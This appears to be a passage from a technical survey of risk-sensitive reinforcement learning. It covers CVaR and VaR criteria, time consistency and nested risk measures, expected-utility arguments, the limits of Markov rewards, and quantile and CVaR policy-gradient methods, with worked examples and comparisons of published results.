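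They tested the method on two small tasks at α = 0.1, using tables of values instead of neural networks. The next table compares the CVaR of the policy it found with that of the policy that maximises expected return, and with the best possible CVaR.

| Task | Highest mean | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

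The method closed about 90% of the gap in the decision tree, but only half in the grid. On both tasks, learning was more stable than with the simpler Q-learning method, which settled on a worse policy in the decision tree.

In the decision tree, the agent first receives a random reward and then has two chances to leave with a certain reward instead of continuing for a riskier one with a higher mean. Kim and Min write that the best policy leaves at the first chance if its total so far is at most −0.2, and at the second if it is at most 1.1. These conditions seem to be reversed, and the best policy should leave when its total is above these thresholds. If the total is high, the certain reward is enough to reach z, so leaving has no deficit. If the total is very low, the agent will probably fall short of z anyway, so the option with the higher mean is better.

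In the grid, the agent gets a reward of about 50 for reaching the goal and about −50 for hitting an obstacle. Every other move has a reward of −1, and moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.7. All three scores are below −50, so collisions probably make up most of the worst tenth of episodes even under the best policy. If they do, CVaR at this level is a poor measure of how often the agent collides, because lowering the probability of collision would hardly change the score until that probability fell below 10%.

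The grid results also depended on initialising the estimates with data from the policy that maximises expected return, as Kim and Min did. Without this step, the agent failed to learn the safer route, even when it varied its starting goal. Varying the goal made learning faster and more consistent when the estimates were initialised this way.

### How many episodes learning needs

Regret measures the cost of learning. It is the difference between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent uses, added up over K episodes. Bastani and colleagues proved regret bounds in 2022 for a class of criteria that includes CVaR, and Wang, Kallus and Sun improved them in 2023 with an algorithm based on the threshold method. For an MDP with S states, A actions and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they showed that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

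√( SAK / α )

Their algorithm matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, under an assumption about the continuity of the returns. Without that assumption, their guarantee is √(SAK) / α. The lower bound means that reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 can require ten times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. We would expect this if only the episodes in the tail are informative, because when the tail is one-tenth the size, it takes ten times as many episodes to collect the same number from it.

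## Consistency over time and the case for expected utility

An agent that plans by VaR or CVaR can decide at the start of an episode which action it will take in a later state, then prefer a different action when it reaches that state. This can happen even if nothing surprising has occurred and the risk level is the same, because the later calculation leaves out outcomes that are no longer possible.

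### A plan reversed

The two-state example of Hau and colleagues shows this. The agent is equally likely to start in s₁ or s₂. In s₂ it receives 10. In s₁ it chooses between a₁, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, and a₂, which always gives 0.

| Criterion | When the agent decides | a₁ | a₂ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.25 | Before the episode | 10 | 0 | a₁ |
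| VaR, α = 0.25 | In s₁ | −50 | 0 | a₂ |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | Before the episode | 0 | 3.33 | a₂ |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | In s₁ | 20 | 0 | a₁ |

The probability of losing 50 rises from 0.2 before the episode to 0.4 in s₁. This moves it above α = 0.25, so VaR reflects the loss in s₁ but not before the episode.

The CVaR agent switches in the opposite direction, toward a₁. Over whole episodes with a₁, the worst three-quarters of returns include every loss of 50, every return of 10 and only a sixth of the returns of 100. From s₁, a return of 10 is no longer possible, so the worst three-quarters include more than half of the returns of 100, and the CVaR of a₁ is much higher.

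An agent that decides again in s₁ scores worse by its original criterion, with a VaR of 0 instead of 10 or a CVaR of 0 instead of 3.33. A designer can avoid this by making the agent keep to its plan, by applying the risk measure at every step instead of once, or by ranking policies by expected utility.

### Keeping to the plan

A trained policy that maps inputs to actions keeps to its plan automatically. An agent that plans again during the episode, as programs that search ahead from each new state do, may depart from its original plan, so it needs some record of that plan.

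For VaR, the record can be the risk level, which changes from 0.25 to 0.5 in s₁, so the agent takes a₁ as planned.

This doesn't work for CVaR. If the agent plans to take a₂, every episode that passes through s₁ is in the tail, so the level at s₁ rises to 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, which is 40 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the agent switches to a₁. But the level of 1 is correct only if the agent takes a₂.

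The agent should instead remember the threshold z from the maximisation formula for CVaR. For this plan, z = 10. In s₁, the average shortfall below z is 10 with a₂ and 0.4 × 60 = 24 with a₁, so the agent still takes a₂.

Keeping to the plan can look strange to someone who sees only the current state. In s₁ the agent turns down a gamble with a CVaR of 20 in favour of a guaranteed 0 because the episode could have started in s₂. An operator who can override the agent may well do so.

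### Nested criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) formally defines time consistency. In terms of rewards, if two plans give the same reward now and the first scores at least as high as the second in every possible next state, a time-consistent criterion must also score the first at least as high now. CVaR at α = 0.75 violates this, because a₁ scores higher than a₂ in s₁ and the plans are identical in s₂, but a₂ scores higher at the start.

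Time consistency severely restricts the possible criteria. If two plans have the same score in every possible next state, they must have the same score now. The current score can therefore depend on the future only through the scores of the next states. With a few basic conditions, such as monotonicity and translation invariance, this leads to the recursion

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + ρ(Vₖ₋₁(s′)) ]

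where ρ is a risk measure, such as CVaR, of the random value of the next state. If the reward is random too, ρ applies to the sum of the reward and that value. Some Markov policy is always optimal for this nested criterion, so the agent doesn't need to remember a threshold or a risk level.

In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) credit Ruszczyński's 2010 paper with introducing MDPs of this kind, their Bellman equations, and versions of value and policy iteration. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses the same recursion for tasks that never end.

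A nested criterion removes the reversal by changing the question. The next table compares nested and static CVaR at α = 0.75.

| Action in s₁ | CVaR in s₁ | CVaR in s₂ | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 20 | 10 | 13.3 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a₁, the nested calculation takes the CVaR of an equal chance of 20 or 10, which is (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 20)/0.75 = 13.3. The agent therefore chooses a₁, both in the plan and in s₁. But the average return over the worst three-quarters of episodes is 0 with this policy and 3.3 with the other, so a designer who wanted the highest static CVaR gets the wrong policy.

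The nested score is higher here because its imaginary opponent has less freedom. Under static CVaR, the opponent can make s₁ less likely and, in exchange, double the probability of the loss within s₁ from 0.4 to 0.8. Under nested CVaR, it can't make this trade and can raise that probability only to 0.53.

In long episodes the nested score can be far more pessimistic, because the opponent gets a new budget at every step. Suppose an agent loses 1 with probability 0.05 at each of 20 independent steps, and α = 0.1. Its mean return is −1 and its static CVaR is about −2.9. The nested CVaR is −0.5 per step, or −10 in total, although only about one episode in 90 million loses 10 or more. This pessimism may be why the policy that applied VaR at every step did so badly in Hau and colleagues' later cliff-walking test.

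A nested criterion makes sense if each step's risk matters in itself, or if someone will reassess the plan at every step by the same rule. It gives no guarantee about the distribution of the total return.

### Learning with a nested criterion

One observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the next state's mean value, but not of most risk measures. CVaR is an exception if the agent chooses a threshold z along with each action, since z − (z − V(s′))⁺/α then has the right mean. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a more general solution. The learner draws a small batch of N possible next states from the same state and action and applies a risk measure to the batch. They define the criterion as the average result over all such batches, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it.

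The simplest example is the average of the lowest value in each batch. With a batch size of N = 2, action a₁ in s₁ scores 0.64 × (−50) + 0.36 × 100 = 4, which is higher than the score for a₂. With N = 3, a₁ scores −17.6, which is lower than the score for a₂. The batch size sets the degree of risk aversion. The learner needs a simulator that it can run several times from the same state.

Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that their Q-learning method's total regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. For episodes of H steps, their bound also contains the factor

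1 + c + c² + … + cᴴ⁻¹

where c is 1 for the mean and N for the lowest value in a batch of N. For ten steps this factor is 10 for the mean and 1,023 for the lowest of two values. A criterion that puts a weight of 0.9 on the batch average and 0.1 on the lowest of two values has c = 1.1, and its factor is only about 16. They note that exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable in general, since earlier work had proved this for exponential utility.

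A version of the method that needs less computation usually reuses earlier choices of action instead of searching for the best ones again. In an eight-step task of assigning workers to jobs, it performed about as well as the full version in half the training time. This comparison used N = 1, which is the ordinary mean, so it did not test risk aversion.

Han and colleagues add a second risk measure to account for uncertainty about the transition probabilities. They illustrate the idea with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. She can calculate that average for each plausible distribution, then take the mean of the worst half of the results. If two distributions are equally plausible and the averages are 10 and 20, her score is 10.

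In their version for MDPs, the agent applies both measures at every step, alternating between updating its beliefs about the transition probabilities and recalculating the values. They prove that this procedure converges to a nearly optimal policy for the training environment. They chose a nested criterion because it is time-consistent.

### The argument for expected utility

Before the episode, choosing between a₁ and a₂ means choosing between two mixtures. Each gives 10 with probability 0.5, and otherwise gives the result of the chosen action. Independence, which VaR and CVaR lack, requires that the shared part of the mixtures not affect the ranking. A criterion with this property must therefore rank a₁ and a₂ the same way before the episode and in s₁.

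John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows if preferences satisfy independence and three other axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate these for sequences of observations and actions:

- Completeness: for any two distributions over outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
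- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function assigns a utility to every outcome and the agent ranks distributions by their mean utility.

A designer can express risk aversion by having the agent maximise the mean of f, a concave function of the total return. This mean is an average over the states that the agent might reach, so a better choice in any one of them raises it. A plan that is optimal at the start therefore remains optimal later, although the agent may need to keep track of the reward it has collected, because f applies to the total.

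Bowling and colleagues note that independence once made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results, but they defend the axiom with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. If the toss gives chocolate, the choice makes no difference, and otherwise it is a choice between an apple and a banana.

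Another argument is that people can exploit an agent whose preferences reverse. Before the episode, the CVaR agent would pay up to 3.33 to have a₁ removed, since it would otherwise take a₁ in s₁ and score 0. Once in s₁, it would pay up to 20 to have a₁ back. A seller could charge 3 to remove a₁ and 19 to restore it. The agent would end up with −72 or 78 after s₁ and 7 after s₂, which is worse in every case than taking a₁ without paying.

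However, this trick works only on an agent that replans without foreseeing that it will. An agent that keeps to its plan refuses the second offer, and one that foresees the second offer refuses the first.

### Whether a different reward can replace a different criterion

If the reward hypothesis is true, a designer can write any dislike of risk into the rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences can be written as rewards.

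The four axioms are enough if rewards may depend on the whole history, because the reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step causes. But reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step and require a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. The discount may depend on the step, but not on the histories that follow.

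Exponential utility with negative λ passes this test if rewards are never negative, because

1 − exp(λ(r + G₁)) = [1 − exp(λr)] + exp(λr) × [1 − exp(λG₁)]

The left side ranks policies as exponential utility does. The right side is an ordinary sum with a reward of 1 − exp(λr) and a discount of exp(λr). A negative reward would make the discount greater than 1, which the fifth axiom excludes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a more general model, in which each step has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows.

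With a constant discount factor, which most algorithms use, a Markov reward cannot express even exponential utility. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if two Markov reward functions rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same way and γ is at least 0.5, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. Replacing a reward with another Markov reward therefore cannot turn the return into an exponential, quadratic or other standard risk-averse utility of the original return.

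To see why, suppose the return is x from the first step plus y from later steps. The new rewards would have to split f(x + y) into a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. If x and y can vary freely, this is possible only if f is a straight line. If f is curved, the value of a later reward depends on how much reward the agent has already collected.

Tree-shaped environments, where each state is reachable by only one route, are an exception. The state then reveals the whole history, so the final reward can be any function of the return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward might not work in another.

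Adding history to the state doesn't always let a reward express a criterion. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the criterion is the mean total minus its variance times a constant greater than 2, the best policy chooses the opposite of what chance gave, so the total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this policy the only optimal one, because its choice depends on the past. They attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom and point out that adding the earlier reward to the state makes the policy expressible. But a variance penalty also violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the criterion's full ranking of policies, even if the reward depends on the full history.

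The same applies to VaR and CVaR. For example, when policies are scored by expected reward, tossing a coin between two equally good policies is as good as following either one, whatever the reward function. But the toss can have a lower CVaR than both policies, as the section on estimation showed.

### Expressing only the best policy

A designer may not care how a reward ranks the other policies as long as it ranks the best one first. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* observes that if she already knows the best policy, and it is deterministic and Markov, she can give a reward of 1 for each action it would take and −1 for any other. But this reward can't help her find the policy, because she has to know the policy to write it.

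*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the intermediate case in which the designer accepts several policies and rejects the rest. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. In most of the paper's tests on small environments, some of the randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward.

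*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a similar limit and shows that reward machines, which let rewards depend on a small memory of past events, can express some rankings that Markov rewards cannot.

For VaR, the natural choice is to give a reward of 1 for reaching a target return and to include the reward collected so far in the state. This works only with the right target. In the three-room example, the best VaR at α = 0.15 is 100, which the agent gets by taking the certain 50 after the room that gives a reward and gambling for 100 after the other room. An agent with a target of 100 finds this policy, but with a target of 50 or 150 it gets a VaR of only 50.

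The right target is the best achievable VaR, which the designer doesn't know until she solves the problem. Xia and Pan's algorithm finds it by solving a series of target problems. The target also depends on the environment. If the gamble's success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the best VaR at α = 0.15 is 50, but an agent with the old target of 100 still gambles after the room that gives no reward. It ends with 0 in 20% of episodes, so its VaR is 0.

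Another reason Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking is that training rarely finds the best policy in complex tasks, so the rewards also have to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

### The defence of tail criteria

Defenders of VaR and CVaR can reply that a designer chooses a policy once, for all the episodes it will run. If a regulator requires that at most 5% of journeys take longer than an hour, the requirement applies to the whole set of journeys, so the agent's preferences halfway through one of them don't matter as long as it follows the policy. On this view, a preference reversal is a reason to stop the agent from replanning with the original risk level, not to change the criterion.

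They can also point out that common engineering requirements violate independence. Suppose the goal is to maximise reward while keeping the average number of accidents below a limit. A fast policy that breaks the limit ranks below a slow policy that respects it. But if the agent follows a very safe third policy most of the time and one of these two the rest of the time, both mixtures may respect the limit, and the one with the fast policy then ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can violate both independence and continuity. A defender of the axioms has to say that this goal is irrational, or that it roughly stands in for an unstated penalty per accident.

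Completeness can also be questioned. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values, and argues that designers should know what they give up when they write a reward function.

These replies are stronger for CVaR than for VaR. Keeping to a plan protects an agent from reversals, but the size of the losses beyond the VaR still matters. CVaR is also closer to expected utility than its failure of independence suggests. Once z is fixed at its best value, the agent maximises the mean of a risk-averse utility function of the return, which rises with a slope of 1/α up to z and is flat above it. An agent that remembers z therefore doesn't reverse its plan.

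The remaining disagreement is about how to choose z. Someone who favours expected utility would set it in advance, according to how much harm a shortfall does. With CVaR, the designer sets α, and z then depends on which policies are available. This is convenient if she cannot put a value on harm, but the same shortfall can then count differently in two tasks where it does the same harm.

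## Policy gradients for quantiles and tails

The exact methods for VaR and CVaR store a value for every pair of a state and a remaining goal or risk level. Robot control and games such as Tetris have too many states for that. Policy gradient methods don't need such a table, but they need an estimate of how the criterion changes with the policy's parameters, θ.

For the mean, the gradient estimate weights each episode's score function by that episode's return. The score function, S = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction to move θ to make the episode's actions more likely. Tail criteria use different weights.

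A one-decision task is enough to check the formulas. The agent chooses policy A, which always returns 50, with probability p, and otherwise chooses policy C, which returns 90 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 100p − 50 if p is at least 0.5. For smaller p, returns of 0 fill the tail and the CVaR is 0.

### The gradient of CVaR

A change in θ affects CVaR in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the returns in the tail, and it moves the upper edge of the tail, which is the VaR, q. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, combined the two effects in one formula. Suppose the returns have a density f. With all integrals running over returns up to q, the CVaR is (1/α) ∫ x f(x) dx, and its gradient is

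∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ x ∇f(x) dx + q f(q) ∇q ]

The tail has probability α whatever θ is, so the gradient of that probability is zero:

∫ ∇f(x) dx + f(q) ∇q = 0

Substituting for f(q)∇q in the first equation leaves (1/α) ∫ (x − q) ∇f(x) dx. The last step is the same as for the mean. Writing ∇f as f ∇log f turns the integral into an expectation, and the environment's transition probabilities drop out:

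∇CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) E[ 1(X ≤ q) (X − q) S ]

In the tail, X − q is negative or zero, so each update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the return fell below the VaR.

In the one-decision task with p above 0.5, the VaR is 50 and only returns of 0 contribute to the gradient. These returns have probability 0.2(1 − p), and the score function for choosing C is −1/(1 − p). The gradient is therefore 0.2(1 − p) × (−50) × (−1/(1 − p)) / 0.1 = 100, which matches the slope of 100p − 50.

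For the mean, any constant baseline gives the right policy gradient on average, but for CVaR the baseline has to be the VaR, q. Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst α of the episodes without subtracting q gives about 17 instead of 100 when p = 0.6. If every return were 100 higher, it would give −150 and push the agent towards C, although the true gradient would still be 100.

Tamar and colleagues' sampling algorithm has four steps:

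1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Estimate the VaR, v, from the sorted returns.
3. For each episode with a return at or below v, multiply its return minus v by its score function. Add up the results and divide by αN.
4. Move θ a small step in this direction and start again.

Like the sorted estimate of CVaR, this estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum when returns are bounded and continuous, smoothness conditions hold, and step sizes shrink. The proof also requires the number of episodes per update to grow without limit. With a step size of 1/i at update i, (log i)⁴ episodes are enough, or about 2,300 at the thousandth update.

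They tested the algorithm on Tetris with α = 0.05 and a fixed 1,000 episodes per update. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting to clear several lines together could earn more points but was risky. The CVaR version reached a higher CVaR and a lower mean than the ordinary policy gradient. Its policy avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points when a piece fills them but make the pile higher in the meantime.

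### The gradient of a quantile

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the return. For continuous returns, F(q) = α whatever θ is. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives ∇F(q) + f(q) ∇q = 0, so

∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q)

The numerator is easy to estimate because F(q) is the mean of a variable that is 1 if X ≤ q and 0 otherwise, so the gradient of F(q) with q held fixed is E[1(X ≤ q) S]. The density f(q) is harder to estimate, and q is unknown and changes with the policy.

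Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, simply leave out the density. It is a positive number, so dividing by it changes the length of a step but not its direction. Their algorithm, QPO, tracks q while it trains the policy. After each episode it makes two updates:

q ← q + η₁ [ α − 1(X ≤ q) ]

θ ← θ − η₂ 1(X ≤ q) S

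The first is the pinball-loss rule for estimating a quantile. The second makes the actions in an episode less likely if its return was at or below q, by an amount that doesn't depend on how far below q the return was. The ratio η₂/η₁ shrinks to zero over training, so the estimate of q has time to settle near the current policy's quantile before the policy changes much. The algorithm resembles Xia and Pan's exact method for VaR, which also alternates between reducing the probability of missing a target and raising the target.

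*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combined two timescales with Q-learning, but searched only for deterministic Markov policies. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, claimed that QPO converges to the globally optimal policy "under certain conditions". The proof in the 2023 paper requires the quantile to be a strictly concave function of θ. (The theorem uses the word "convex", but a later assumption gives the opposite sign, which maximisation needs.) There is no reason to expect this with neural networks, and without it the algorithm may stop at a local maximum.

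Convergence is slow even in the concave case. With the best step sizes, the bound on the mean squared error of θ after k episodes falls almost in proportion to k^(−2/3). At that rate, making the typical error ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many episodes.

A variant called QPPO updates the policy several times per episode. It cuts each episode off at randomly chosen lengths and tracks a separate quantile for each length. It therefore maximises the average of these quantiles instead of the quantile of the full return. With discounting, the two objectives differ little if even the shortest length is long. QPPO also limits how far one episode can change the policy, as the ordinary policy-gradient algorithm PPO does. Jiang and colleagues report that both algorithms achieve better quantiles than existing methods on investment and inventory tasks.

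### Wasted episodes and flat tails

At α = 0.05, about 95% of episodes contribute nothing to the CVaR gradient. In a batch of 400, only 20 are in the tail, and the one at its edge has zero weight. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that sampling only from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 here. QPO has a similar problem, since every episode updates its estimate of q but only episodes with returns at or below q change the policy.

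A flat tail is worse because even the bad episodes then contribute nothing to the gradient. In the one-decision task with p below 0.5, every episode in the tail returns 0, which is also the VaR. The weight X − q is zero for all of them, so the policy stops changing. Its CVaR stays at 0, although always choosing A would give a CVaR of 50.

Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. If the worst fraction β of returns are all equal and β is greater than α, the learner can escape only when a batch happens to contain so few of these returns that they don't fill its tail. The probability of this happening within n updates is at most

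n × exp( −2N(β − α)² )

For a million updates with N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this is less than one in ten million. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to discrete returns so that they satisfy the theory's assumptions. The barrier remains in practice, because the weights in the tail are then only about as large as the noise.

Greenberg and colleagues' main example is a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a random payment, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. The payment averages only 6.4 points over all crossings, so the short path has the higher mean return. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, it averages about 76, so the long path has the higher CVaR.

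The standard CVaR gradient fails to find the long path. During training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, so they all had the same low return. The tail usually contains episodes where the agent paid the guard or never reached the target, so the learner never uses a successful trip along the long path. This is the blindness to success that Kim and Min tried to avoid by varying the agent's starting goal.

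### Harder conditions and a gradually tighter risk level

Greenberg and colleagues' solution, CeSoR, separates bad luck from bad decisions. It aims to show the learner many unlucky conditions, such as a guard who demands a large payment, along with successful behaviour under those conditions.

For the first part, a sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns and chooses them more often. In the maze, it can change the probability of a guard and the average payment. For a self-driving car, it could choose the hours for collecting data. Importance weights correct for the changed frequencies. For the second part, training starts with a risk level of 1, which includes every episode, and gradually lowers the level to α.

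On a driving task, a server-allocation task and the maze, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR gradient and reached a higher CVaR and a higher mean. In sample episodes from the driving task, an agent trained on the mean had an accident, the standard CVaR agent stayed too far behind the car in front, and the CeSoR agent kept a safe distance. Greenberg and colleagues used risk levels as low as 0.01. Tamar and colleagues had found that importance sampling made learning on Tetris more than twice as fast at a risk level of 0.01.

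The sampler needs some control over the environment, which a simulator usually allows but recorded data doesn't. Tightening the risk level doesn't need this control, but it can fail in a different way. In the one-decision task, C has the higher mean, so an agent that starts with a risk level of 1 learns to choose C. If it still chooses A in 5% of episodes, the CVaR gradient favours A only when the risk level is between 0.19 and 0.24. Above that range the gradient favours C, and below that range the tail is flat. If the level falls through this range too quickly, the agent stays with C, the worse policy at α = 0.1.

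Other remedies change the policy or the rewards. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a policy trained on the mean return with an adjustable one. This works best if cautious and risk-neutral agents would act alike in most states. Kim and Min's predictive method, which reweights the rewards, also has a policy-gradient version.

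Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the return X with the smaller of X and a fixed cap z, then maximises the mean. This is the same as minimising the mean deficit below z, so every episode contributes. In the one-decision task with a cap of 50, A scores 50 and C scores 40, so the gradient favours A for every p. But the method depends on setting the cap correctly. With a cap of 90, A scores 50 and C scores 72, so the agent chooses C.

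### Adding quantile gradients to CVaR

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the definition of CVaR as the average of the quantiles below α. Their objective is

(1 − ω) × CVaR_α(X) + ω × (average of VaR_β(X) over β from 0 to α)

where ω is between 0 and 1. (Their formula has the two weights the other way round, but their algorithm uses them as here.) Both terms equal the CVaR, so ω doesn't affect which policy is best. It does affect learning, because the second term has a recursion that can learn from every step of every episode.

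That recursion is the one from VaR Q-learning by Hau and colleagues. A neural network predicts ten quantiles of the future return for each state. At the start of an episode, the learner draws a risk level between 0 and α. After each reward, it updates the level as Hau and colleagues do. It then rates the action by

αₜ − P( r + γ v(s′, U) < v(s, αₜ) )

where αₜ is the current level, v(s, αₜ) is the predicted quantile and U is a random level between 0 and 1. The rating is positive if the step made the agent less likely than expected to fall short. The learner makes actions with positive ratings more likely, averages the ratings over several steps ahead to reduce noise, and adds the result to the ordinary CVaR gradient.

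The policy itself depends only on the state. The level influences how the learner rates an action, but the finished policy doesn't use it.

The claim that the extra term leaves the objective unchanged doesn't fully hold for the updates. Like QPO, the rating leaves out the density, so the update gives too little weight to parts of the tail where returns are sparse, which can include the rarest and largest losses. In two of the three experiments, Luo and Delage reduce ω to zero during training, so the last part of training uses the ordinary CVaR gradient.

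The three tasks used to test the method each offer a safe option and a noisy one, whose noise is normally distributed with a mean of zero.

| Task | Basic rewards | Noisy option | Standard deviation of noise | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −1 per step, 10 at the goal | The shortest path | 30, once | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 100 for landing safely, plus smaller rewards | Landing on the right half of the ground | 100, once | 0.2 |
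| Inverted pendulum | 1 per step while upright | Positions above 0.01 | 10 at every step | 0.2 |

The noise matters a lot at these risk levels. The maze's noise alone has a CVaR of about −53, so a detour is worthwhile unless it adds more than about 53 steps.

All methods updated the policy after every 20 episodes, and the results are averages over ten training runs. Luo and Delage publish learning curves but no table of scores, so it is easier to tell which method did best than how large the differences were.

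| Method | Maze | LunarLander | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient alone | Failed to learn | Slower than return capping and the combined method | Slow, but mostly avoided the noise |
| Predictive CVaR gradient | Improved at first, then failed | Failed to learn | High return, but didn't reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but took the safe path only in some runs | High return, but landed on the safe side less often than the combined method | High return, but didn't reliably avoid the noise |
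| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR gradient | Faster than the CVaR gradient, slower than the others |
| CVaR and quantile gradients combined | Quickly learned the safe path | Landed on the safe side almost every time, highest CVaR | High return, and avoided the noise |

They also trained a risk-neutral agent for comparison. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment.

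The small batches put the plain CVaR gradient at a disadvantage. At α = 0.1, a batch of 20 has two episodes in its tail, and if the second-lowest return is the estimated VaR, only one has a nonzero weight. Luo and Delage note that the original mixture-policy paper used larger batches and that return capping originally reused old data, so their results may differ from earlier ones. Return capping also had an advantage because Luo and Delage gave it the correct cap in the maze and chose the best of four caps in the other tasks.

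In LunarLander and the pendulum task, the agent can avoid the noise without giving up any mean return. Only the maze, where the safe path is longer, tests whether the agent will accept a lower mean for a better tail.

Luo and Delage prove that, for a policy that takes the risk level as an input, small enough updates never lower the learned values. The proof assumes a known model and a separate parameter for each action at each combination of state and risk level. The experiments use a policy that depends only on the state, and Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge for it.

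### Maximising the mean subject to a risk limit

A designer may want the highest mean return among policies whose CVaR is at least some number b. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier μ, a price for each point of CVaR below the limit, and works with

E[X] + μ [ CVaR_α(X) − b ]

The policy parameters move in the direction that raises this expression. The multiplier μ rises when the CVaR is below b and falls when it is above b, but never below zero. In 2018, Chow and colleagues published policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms of this kind for limits on either CVaR or VaR, and proved that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies.

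Suppose the limit in the one-decision task is b = 20 at α = 0.1. The mean is 72 − 22p, so the agent should choose A just often enough to meet the limit, which gives p = 0.7 and a mean of 56.6. The two gradients cancel at μ = 0.22, because raising p lowers the mean by 22 points per unit of p and raises CVaR by 100. However, with this μ, always choosing C scores 67.6 and p = 0.7 scores 56.6, so p = 0.7 is only a local solution. If the agent starts with p below 0.5, the CVaR gradient is zero, so the multiplier rises without effect while the gradient of the mean moves the agent further towards C.

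A VaR limit is easier to handle because it limits the probability of a return below b, and computing the gradient of that probability requires neither the density nor an estimate of the quantile. With b = 50 and α = 0.1, the agent has to keep this probability, 0.2(1 − p), at or below 0.1. Its gradient is −0.2 for every p, so there is no plateau.

The learner also has to estimate how far the policy is from its limit. For a CVaR limit, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that when α is small and this distance is proportional to the gap between CVaR and VaR, the squared relative noise of the estimate scales as 1/(αN), where N is the number of episodes. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 then requires ten times as many episodes for the same precision.

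### Mean-variance gradients

Every episode contributes to the mean and variance, which together limit how bad the tail can be. VaR and CVaR can be at most √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations below the mean, which is three standard deviations at α = 0.1. For C, the bound implies a CVaR of at least −36, while the true value is 0.

The gradient of the variance is

∇Var(X) = E[X² S] − 2 E[X] E[X S]

The last term is a product of two expectations, so using the same episode for both factors gives a biased estimate. Two solutions are to use separate episodes for each factor, or to track the mean return with a larger step size than the policy's, as QPO does with the quantile. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor published a policy-gradient method for mean-variance criteria in 2012, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh published actor-critic methods in 2013. Tamar and colleagues later warned that mean-variance criteria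 underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

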